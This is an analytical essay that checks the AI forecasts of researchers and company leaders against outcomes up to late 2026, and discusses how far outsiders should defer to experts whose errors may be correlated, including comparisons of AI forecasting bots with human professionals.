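Three of the ten tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Missing all three would leave Brundage with seven, too few to win, so AI has to match exceptional people in at least one of them. This explains why users gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning early in 2025 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, even though they also gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and 90% that it would translate arbitrary proofs into a form that a computer can check.

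In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". AI seems to have solved some of the easier ones, but the judges haven't ruled. Whatever they decide, the bet won't test his theory, because it concerns what AI can do by a certain date, and Brundage could win with a system full of symbolic parts.

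### LeCun and Sutton

Yann LeCun thinks human-level AI needs a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts what will happen in the physical world, including the effects of the system's own actions. He believes text contains too little information to learn one from. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said he believed no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

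GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind the following year. LeCun could argue that answering a question isn't the same as understanding tables, and robots' trouble with housework partly supports this defence. But he had said that a text-trained model would never learn a particular fact, and models soon behaved as if they had learned it.

His broader claim is still open. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). In January 2025 he also predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use them as the central component of an AI system. The period he gave ends between 2028 and 2030, and today's leading systems are still built around language models. In September 2026 he was still calling these models a dead end for human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy.

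In September 2025, Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate people, have no real goals and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. This surprised people who had used his essay "The Bitter Lesson" to defend these models. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, but he gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast yet. Companies have since relied more on reinforcement learning, though their models still begin by learning from human text.

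The critics disagree about what language models lack. Sutton told *Nature*, in an article carried by Scientific American, that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". The same article reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Averaging the forecasts of Tetlock's hedgehogs helped because their errors ran in opposite directions. These three critics all doubt language models, so averaging their views would not cancel any error in that shared doubt.

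### Chollet's moving test

In a 2019 paper, François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. He argued that skill isn't intelligence, because developers can give a program skill at chess by supplying enough practice games. Each puzzle in his test, ARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a new rule, so memorised answers are little use.

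Chollet's theory implied that making models larger would not be enough to solve such puzzles. This held up well at first. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the tests, reports that the best language model scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called it a breakthrough, though he still didn't consider it AGI. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%.

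He and his colleagues have since written harder versions. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize, the best score at release was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

When o3 appeared, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI. Replacing a beaten test is consistent with that definition, though critics could accuse him of changing the standard after AI met it. The replacements do seem to be holding up for less time. The first version of his test resisted AI for five years, while scores on the third passed 60% within six months. A high score doesn't show whether his theory is right, because he defined intelligence by how efficiently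 a system learns, and these models have had far more training than any person.

### Brooks's scorecards

In his 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that AGI was much further off than many pundits claimed. He pointed out that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first computing course. This was a fair description of 2017, but he used it to argue that AI was a long way from improving itself, and AI systems now write a good deal of working code. Brooks was 62, the age at which Rutherford dismissed atomic power, and he admitted in the essay that he should "probably be wary" of Clarke's rule about elderly scientists who call things impossible.

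On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has graded them in public every January since. One was that a widely agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later counted this as correct because of language models. His timing was good, but the grade is generous because language models are a form of deep learning.

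He has done better on machines that move. He expected self-driving cars to spread much more slowly than their makers promised, and they did. He remains just as sceptical of humanoid robots, and told Marcus that no deployed one is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Both views fit his theory that seeing and moving are the hard part of intelligence.

Many of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year, which favours a pessimist in the early gradings. Someone who said in 2018 that none of twenty inventions would arrive before 2030 could claim a nearly perfect record for a decade, even if all twenty arrived in 2029.

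### Hinton on radiologists

The enthusiasts have made equally confident mistakes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. In 2022 Marcus wrote in Nautilus that not a single radiologist had been replaced. He pointed out that most systems analyzed only images, largely ignoring the patient's written history, and that they sometimes mistook dirt on a scan for something medically important.

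Hinton's theory that networks learn to recognise patterns gave him good reason to expect progress in reading scans, but it didn't cover how much of a radiologist's job that is. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is partly an honest correction and partly the timing defence that Tetlock heard from his experts. Hinton's advice would have done harm if medical schools had followed it, because hospitals still needed radiologists.

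### The heads of the AI companies

Company leaders often express their theory of intelligence as a belief in scaling, but they also need money for data centres. Fortune notes that their forecasts help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars. This makes it hard to tell whether a wrong forecast came from a mistaken theory or from salesmanship.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. Redwood Research quotes his description of a system that can work alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood points out that it isn't clear whether he meant this as the minimum for powerful AI or a typical case. His forecast would also still be defensible if 2026 ended without such a system, because he said only that it could come that early.

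Another of Amodei's forecasts is easier to check. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that in May 2026, fourteen months later, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. So he missed his date even at his own company, which probably uses AI unusually heavily. But many people who thought the forecast absurd were probably further from the truth.

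Elon Musk's record is worse. He forecast that AI would outsmart any single person by the end of 2025, and it didn't. On 31 August 2026, he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says that Musk only moved the date, and that Musk ignored two offers to bet a million dollars. The new claim differs slightly because it leaves out physical work, but Musk apparently didn't explain why the first one had failed.

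Other claims are too vague to score. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered himself "70 to 80% there", and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought AGI had already arrived. Huang was thinking of an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

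### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, is much more specific. Its theory is that AI will do more and more AI research, which will speed up progress and produce AIs that are better at research. The scenario includes monthly figures, so readers could check its early predictions before the most dramatic ones were due.

Early in 2026 they estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. According to Todd, their later estimate was 70–90%. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 26 months, and at 70% about 33, so AI would reach that level between late May and late December 2027.

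The forecasters were too cautious about revenue. Their scenario has the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Todd also notes that the scenario showed what the forecasters considered the most likely course of events. Their median dates were later, because they thought long delays were more likely than events happening much sooner. Some delay relative to the scenario is therefore consistent with what they believed in 2025.

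These results support the forecasters' reading of recent trends. They are much weaker evidence for the theory that AI will dramatically speed up AI research, because most of that speedup happens in 2027 in the scenario.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Sceptics often cite the AAAI report as proof that most researchers agree with them. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) says that 24 experienced researchers worked on the AAAI report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They also surveyed AAAI's wider community, and about 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

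The survey had 475 respondents. Of these, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group, and about a fifth were students. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports the result as 76% of all 475, but respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% would be roughly 110 to 200 people.

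Many of them also seem to have favoured symbolic methods. When asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning, 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. AAAI doesn't explain how to measure this share. Machine learning researchers might have answered differently, but AI Impacts didn't ask its respondents this question.

Fortune presents the result as support for LeCun, but he was talking only about language models, whereas the survey asked about all current approaches. These already included reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which the report discusses. Respondents therefore can't all claim that the later success of such models is irrelevant to their answers.

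Progress since then in mathematics, coding and ARC counts against anyone who expected current approaches to stall soon. It doesn't prove the 76% wrong, because the question they answered set no date and AGI requires much more than these tests measure. Slow progress in robotics somewhat supports their view, at least if AGI includes physical work. Announcements by company leaders are no evidence either way.

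The respondents may also have been judging older systems. Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, because their impressions are a year or two out of date. Brooks, who chaired another chapter, thought participants in public discussion were too ready to believe the hype, but both could be right, since they were talking partly about different people.

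### Does success with tools vindicate scaling?

The sceptics' best reply to recent progress is that companies quietly stopped relying on scale. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus describes the central program of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as largely a set of IF-THEN rules with 486 branch points, nested 12 levels deep. He says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once, and concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

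He is right that such a product doesn't test pure scaling. But programmers have been writing IF-THEN rules for about seventy years, and the same rules wrapped around GPT-2 would have been useless. To find out how much the rules and the model each contribute, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

ARC-AGI-3 offers a rough comparison of this kind. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory, a gain of 37 points. But newer models raised the best score by 62 points between March and September, and ARC Prize treats the standard-harness result as the like-for-like figure. Managing a model's memory also isn't much like writing logical rules about a puzzle.

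Results in mathematics fit Marcus's view less well. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad with a system that wrote proofs for a symbolic checker. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold with language models that, according to the companies, worked in ordinary language. Symbolic checkers may have helped in training, but the models apparently didn't need one to solve the problems.

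Hybrid systems still beat purely neural models on some tasks. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which the hybrid hadn't seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely. The hybrid also used far less energy. These results support his claim that planners generalise better, though the puzzle has the kind of explicit rules that suit a planner.

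If "neurosymbolic" includes every system that can run code, nearly every AI product qualifies, and the theory predicts little. A more useful question is whether the hand-written part of successful systems will become more important, as Marcus should expect, or whether better models will make it unnecessary, as Sutton should expect.

### The five tests applied

The table sorts the main claims by how they stand in October 2026.

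| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves with its table | Refuted, if answering correctly counts as learning |
| Marcus, 2022: scaling may be near its limits for reasoning | Refuted, though hedged |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years | Refuted for the whole job |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any person by about the end of 2025 | Refuted |
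| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Refuted on the date |
| Chollet: larger models alone will not solve ARC | Borne out until 2024, then overtaken by a new method |
| Brooks, 2018: self-driving cars will spread slowly | Borne out |
| *AI 2027*: rapid progress through 2026 | Mostly borne out, somewhat late |
| *AI 2027*: AI research speeds itself up dramatically | Unresolved |
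| Marcus, LeCun and Sutton: language models are the wrong route to human-level AI | Unresolved |

LeCun's claim about the table comes closest to passing all five tests. It followed from his theory, it was wrong, and it erred in the direction the theory implied. He has kept the theory, though he could fairly say that this example was never essential to it. Comparing him with outsiders is harder because hardly anyone recorded a forecast on the same question. Gwern expected larger models to learn about the world from text and did better on the general point, but he also had a theory.

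Marcus's error about reasoning fails the outsider test more clearly, because Hypermind's forecasters, who had no reputation to protect, also expected far too little progress in mathematics in 2022. His theory may have made him more pessimistic than they were, but it can't explain a mistake they shared.

Hinton's forecast, which he later partly withdrew, passes the first three tests. Radiologists who knew what their work involved were well placed to forecast better. Chollet did the most to avoid having a pet theory, because he built a test that his opponents could pass and acknowledged it when they did.

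## How much should an outsider defer to experts who share a theory?

An outsider can't settle open questions, such as whether language models can lead to human-level AI, from the records of individual theorists, but can look at what most experts think. The experts' agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it separately than if they learned it from the same people.

### How experts come to share errors

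The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that established authorities certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and accept the claims that those authorities consider fundamental. A degree is therefore partly a sign of agreement with the previous generation. Peer review can have a similar effect, because journals and funders ask established researchers to judge new work. If the reviewers all accept a theory, they may mistake a proposal that rejects it for a badly designed one. The researcher who proposed it then has trouble getting the results that might change the reviewers' minds.

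Funders can push a whole field in one direction, as ARPA did when it concentrated its money on a few centres for symbolic AI. Goldman adds that researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for grants may get used to exaggerating how well their evidence supports their findings. An outsider will struggle to notice this, because the other experts he might ask have the same incentive to exaggerate.

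The standing of leading figures matters too. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea on American life scientists. Of 12,935 elite researchers, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these 452 had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to collect other papers on the same topic, and the economists treated each collection as a subfield.

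This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. The economists matched them with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive, choosing starting papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations. They then compared the change in publication after a death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields, so that trends affecting both groups equally would cancel out.

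After a star died, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% (about 3% to 15%, given the standard error). The increase was largest among papers that later ranked in the top 1% for citations, which rose by about 38%. Most of the new authors had done little or no earlier work in the subfield, and the growth came from papers that cited none of its existing literature.

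The stars don't seem to have blocked rivals directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since more of them entered a field after the deaths of the most cited stars. Fewer entered where the star's collaborators held influential positions, but this is only a correlation.

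The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's main topics and didn't overturn its earlier results, so these findings don't show that the stars were wrong. The economists also warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as those that need very expensive equipment. Much of today's AI research needs such equipment. They note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories, which is some evidence against Clarke's rule about elderly scientists. Still, if a famous researcher's presence discourages people from trying other ideas, the field produces fewer results that could correct its forecasts.

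While academics risk looking foolish if they forecast rapid progress, AI company employees who own shares gain if investors expect it. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could be because companies chose to study more promising drugs. Similarly, people who already expect AI soon are probably more likely to join an AI company, so they may have been optimistic before they owned shares. The heads of these companies have also predicted recent progress more accurately than most other forecasters, so an outsider can't assume that their financial interest makes them wrong.

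### How a thousand experts can count as three

Suppose each expert's forecast of a date has an error with two parts, one that everyone in the field shares and one of the expert's own. Let r be the proportion of the errors' variance that comes from the shared part. This is also the correlation between any two experts' errors. Averaging n forecasts removes most of the individual parts but none of the shared part. If σ² is the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the average's error is

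σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent experts, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. A group whose errors correlate is therefore only as accurate as a smaller group of independent experts, whose number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 experts and an r of 0.3, the effective number is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. It would be 2.7 with ten experts and about 3.3 with a million, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

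If a single expert's date is typically wrong by 20 years, the average of 1,000 independent experts would typically be wrong by about eight months. If their errors were correlated with an r of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by 11 years. The problem isn't visible in the experts' answers, because a shared error shifts them all by the same amount. A statistician who assumed independent errors would calculate a standard error of about six months from the same thousand answers.

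The 0.3 is only an illustration. To measure r, researchers would need forecasts from the same experts on many questions with known outcomes, and those outcomes couldn't all depend on one thing, such as how fast language models improve.

Adding experts from a different school of thought can help more than adding more from the same school. Suppose five experts come from each of two schools, with a correlation of 0.3 within each school and none between them. These ten count as about 4.5 independent experts, which is more than a thousand experts from one school would count as with the same correlation. Tetlock's hedgehogs benefited in this way when he averaged forecasts based on opposing theories.

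Goldman makes a related point about yes-or-no questions. Suppose an outsider thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert supports it. If she would support it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, her support is four times as likely if it is true, so the outsider's probability should rise to 80%. A second expert who is equally reliable and independent would raise it to 94%. But if the second expert just repeats the first one's opinion four times out of five, whether or not the claim is true, his agreement leaves the probability at 80%. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. His agreement would raise the probability if he checked the first expert's reasoning and would sometimes catch a mistake.

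### Goldman's signs of expertise

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree. The table applies them to the dispute between researchers who favored symbolic AI and those who favored neural networks, as a novice might have seen it in 1970.

| Evidence | What a novice could have found in 1970 | Side it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Minsky and Papert had proofs, and their opponents had no good way to train larger networks | Symbols |
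| Agreement from other experts | Most AI researchers worked with symbols | Symbols |
| Credentials and other experts' ratings | Minsky had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour | Symbols |
| Interests and biases | Both sides wanted research money | Neither |
| Track record | Simon and Newell's chess forecast had failed, and Rosenblatt's perceptrons did not recognise people and call out their names | Neither |

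A careful novice would have backed symbolic AI. That choice was reasonable for someone who wanted useful programs within ten years, but it would have misled anyone asking which approach would eventually work. The first three kinds of evidence weren't independent, because Minsky's standing affected which arguments other researchers accepted.

Goldman suggests that a novice, without judging the arguments directly, can watch whether one side keeps answering the other's objections while its own objections go unanswered. He warns that quick, smooth replies may show only that someone is good at debating. By this standard Minsky and Papert won in 1970, because their opponents couldn't answer them without a training method that nobody popularised until 1986.

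Alvin Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. If astronomers keep being right, people have reason to trust them without understanding their calculations. There were few such checks on AI researchers in 1970. There are many more today, though they mostly concern benchmarks a few years ahead.

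The philosopher Mizrahi is more sceptical of experts. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he argues that they have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgments aren't significantly more likely to be true. The second claim seems too strong for forecasting, because Tetlock's experts did far better than undergraduates, and participants in the 2022 tournament did far better than the educated public. Experts can have the same biases as novices and still know much more.

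### Starting from elite opinion

In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommended starting from elite opinion. He would then ask what a broad coalition of trusted people would conclude if they had his evidence and were trying to be accurate. Someone who can't convince such people should doubt his own reasoning.

Consulting people outside the field gives some protection against errors that AI researchers share, because a judge or a physicist didn't learn about AI from the field's textbooks. But many of these people will have taken their view of AI from AI researchers, and their opinions then add little.

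Elite opinion has also been a poor starting point for forecasting AI recently. The economists and policy specialists on the LEAP panel are roughly the kind of people Beckstead has in mind, and the panel's benchmark forecasts were too low. His second step might have helped. Someone who read the first papers on scaling laws in 2020 could have asked what sensible people would conclude from them. But that reader would have had to imagine the answer, and an enthusiast and a sceptic would probably have imagined different ones.

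The rule concerns what to believe, not which research to pursue. A researcher can sensibly work on an idea that he thinks has a 10% chance of success if the benefit would be large and few others are trying. Geoffrey Hinton could therefore have had good reason to work on neural networks in 2005, even though he couldn't have persuaded a broad coalition that they would succeed.

### Epistemic modesty

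Gregory Lewis, a doctor, argued for greater deference in his 2017 essay "In defence of epistemic modesty". He reasons that if his judgment conflicts with that of many people who are at least as reliable, his is probably wrong. He distinguishes the probability a person reaches by their own reasoning from the one they hold after taking everyone else's opinion into account. He thinks people should act on the second but can still tell others the first, since a group learns nothing new from members who only repeat its consensus.

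Lewis argues that outsiders are biased too, so a critic who wants to overrule experts because of their bias has to show that he is less biased than they are.

When experts share errors, an outsider who doesn't share them should give his own view more weight. If he is as accurate as a single expert and his errors are independent of theirs, he gets the most accurate average by counting himself as one expert and weighting their average forecast by their effective number. Against 1,000 independent experts, his own view would get a weight of 0.1%. Against 1,000 experts whose errors correlate with each other at r = 0.3, it would get 23%, or 7% if his typical error were twice as large as an expert's. But if he is as accurate as an expert and his errors correlate with theirs as strongly as theirs do with each other, he counts as just one more expert, with a weight of 0.1%.

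The chance that experts share an error is therefore a good reason to be less sure of their consensus, but a weaker reason for outsiders to prefer their own views. Most outsiders also got their ideas about AI from some group of experts, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of experts' errors.

Modesty is hard to apply to AI because it isn't clear whose view to adopt. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers, their forecasts of when AI could do every task and when it could do every occupation were decades apart, so someone who defers to them still has to decide which forecast better represents what they think.

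### When an outsider might know better

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this much modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks an outsider should ask whether anyone would gain by correcting a particular mistake. Investors who notice that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which raises the price, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find obvious bargains. But in many institutions, the people who could correct a mistake gain little by doing so.

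One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was too tight before it changed course in 2013. He had followed economists who criticised the bank, so he was choosing between experts rather than overruling all of them. In another example, he tried treating his wife's winter depression with far more lamps than usual, after finding no studies of whether much stronger light would help. He reported that it seemed to work, but one case is weak evidence.

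His argument fits AI research in 1970 quite well. A researcher who realised that nobody had proved larger networks useless had no easy way to benefit from knowing it. If he had worked on them, he would probably have lost his chance of ARPA money and then waited many years for a good training method. The consensus against networks could therefore last even though the evidence for it was weak.

But someone can be right that a consensus is badly supported and still choose a worse alternative. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make forecasts based on computing power irrelevant, and no such approach has appeared so far. Unlike in 1970, investors can now make or lose a great deal of money on how fast AI improves, so an outsider should be slower to assume that everyone has missed something important about the next few years. This reason for deference is weaker for forecasts about 2050,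 because hardly anyone will be paid for getting those right.

### Pooling forecasts and dividing questions

An outsider can reduce shared error by combining forecasts from groups with different theories, but the forecasters also need to be good. Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models. In spring 2026, combinations of the best two to ten bots did about equally well, but adding weaker bots made the combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best ten bots together scored 0.26 points per question below a team of professional human forecasters, while all 274 bots together scored 12.08 points below.

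Many bots use the same few language models, so they may make similar mistakes. The developer of the best open-source bot in the spring tournament included one model because it correlated weakly with the others. For a question about AI, an outsider could similarly ask someone who trusts scaling, someone who works on symbolic methods and someone who builds robots, and compare their answers with a trend line.

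An outsider should also ask each group only about things on which it has a record or relevant experience. To forecast whether AI will do most of radiologists' work by 2035, for example, he could ask machine learning researchers whether AI will be technically capable of it, and radiologists and hospital managers whether hospitals would then use it that way. If the researchers say 80%, and the radiologists and managers say 30% assuming the technology works, the combined probability is 24%. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong partly because he based all of it on his knowledge of the technology.

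Forecasters who divide a question into successive events must estimate the probability of the second event assuming that the first has happened. Otherwise, multiplying the two probabilities gives the wrong answer. Considering too many detailed scenarios can also make forecasts worse, as it did for Tetlock's foxes.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become good enough at forecasting to provide another opinion on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes results from July 2026 on the Institute's own benchmark. The benchmark's questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and from prediction websites. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters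 were equally accurate, a difference like the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026. Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving its best bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions. In the table, a score of 0 means the two teams did equally well.

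| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two tournaments was too small to be statistically significant. The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could really have been better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the spring, and Wilson reports that four did so in the summer.

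An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and machines, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, takes the view that bots are now close to human performance but that such contests are more like exhibitions than strict tests.

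Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a stronger objection to the ForecastBench results. It argues that many of the questions from prediction websites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered by looking up data. It adds that nobody has examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but a system that copies a market price would still be one of Goldman's reflectors.

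### Why short-range success leaves long-range forecasts open

The spring tournament's questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, would be settled within about five months. Forecasting gets harder over longer time spans, even for the best forecasters. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen about as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but we can't infer from it how accurate anyone will be thirty years ahead.

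Researchers can't wait decades to find out how well a language model makes long-range forecasts, and old questions are a poor test for a model that was trained on text about what happened next. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then have it forecast those events. The best existing evidence is a study of 25-year forecasts made by humans.

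Long-range questions about AI are also often conditional, such as what would happen if governments restricted large training runs. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now studying conditional questions with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the effect, which they can't do with history.

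Forecasters seem to be especially bad at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, both the best human forecasters and the best AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians haven't confirmed it. Some specialists think such misses are one correlated error, since all these questions depend on how fast AI improves. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before, works badly for AI, and that a big idea such as scaling works better. If so, AI would be an exception to Tetlock's finding that foxes, who draw on many ideas, forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one.

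Metaculus gave the same prompt to all 65 bots it ran itself. For yes-or-no questions, the prompt included the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for a question about the next three months, but it could make all 65 bots too cautious about a technology that is changing quickly.

Giving a bot a different theory doesn't easily solve this. Specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a bot instructed to forecast as though it expected AI to advance very fast would give higher probabilities for everything to do with AI, without working out what that view implies.
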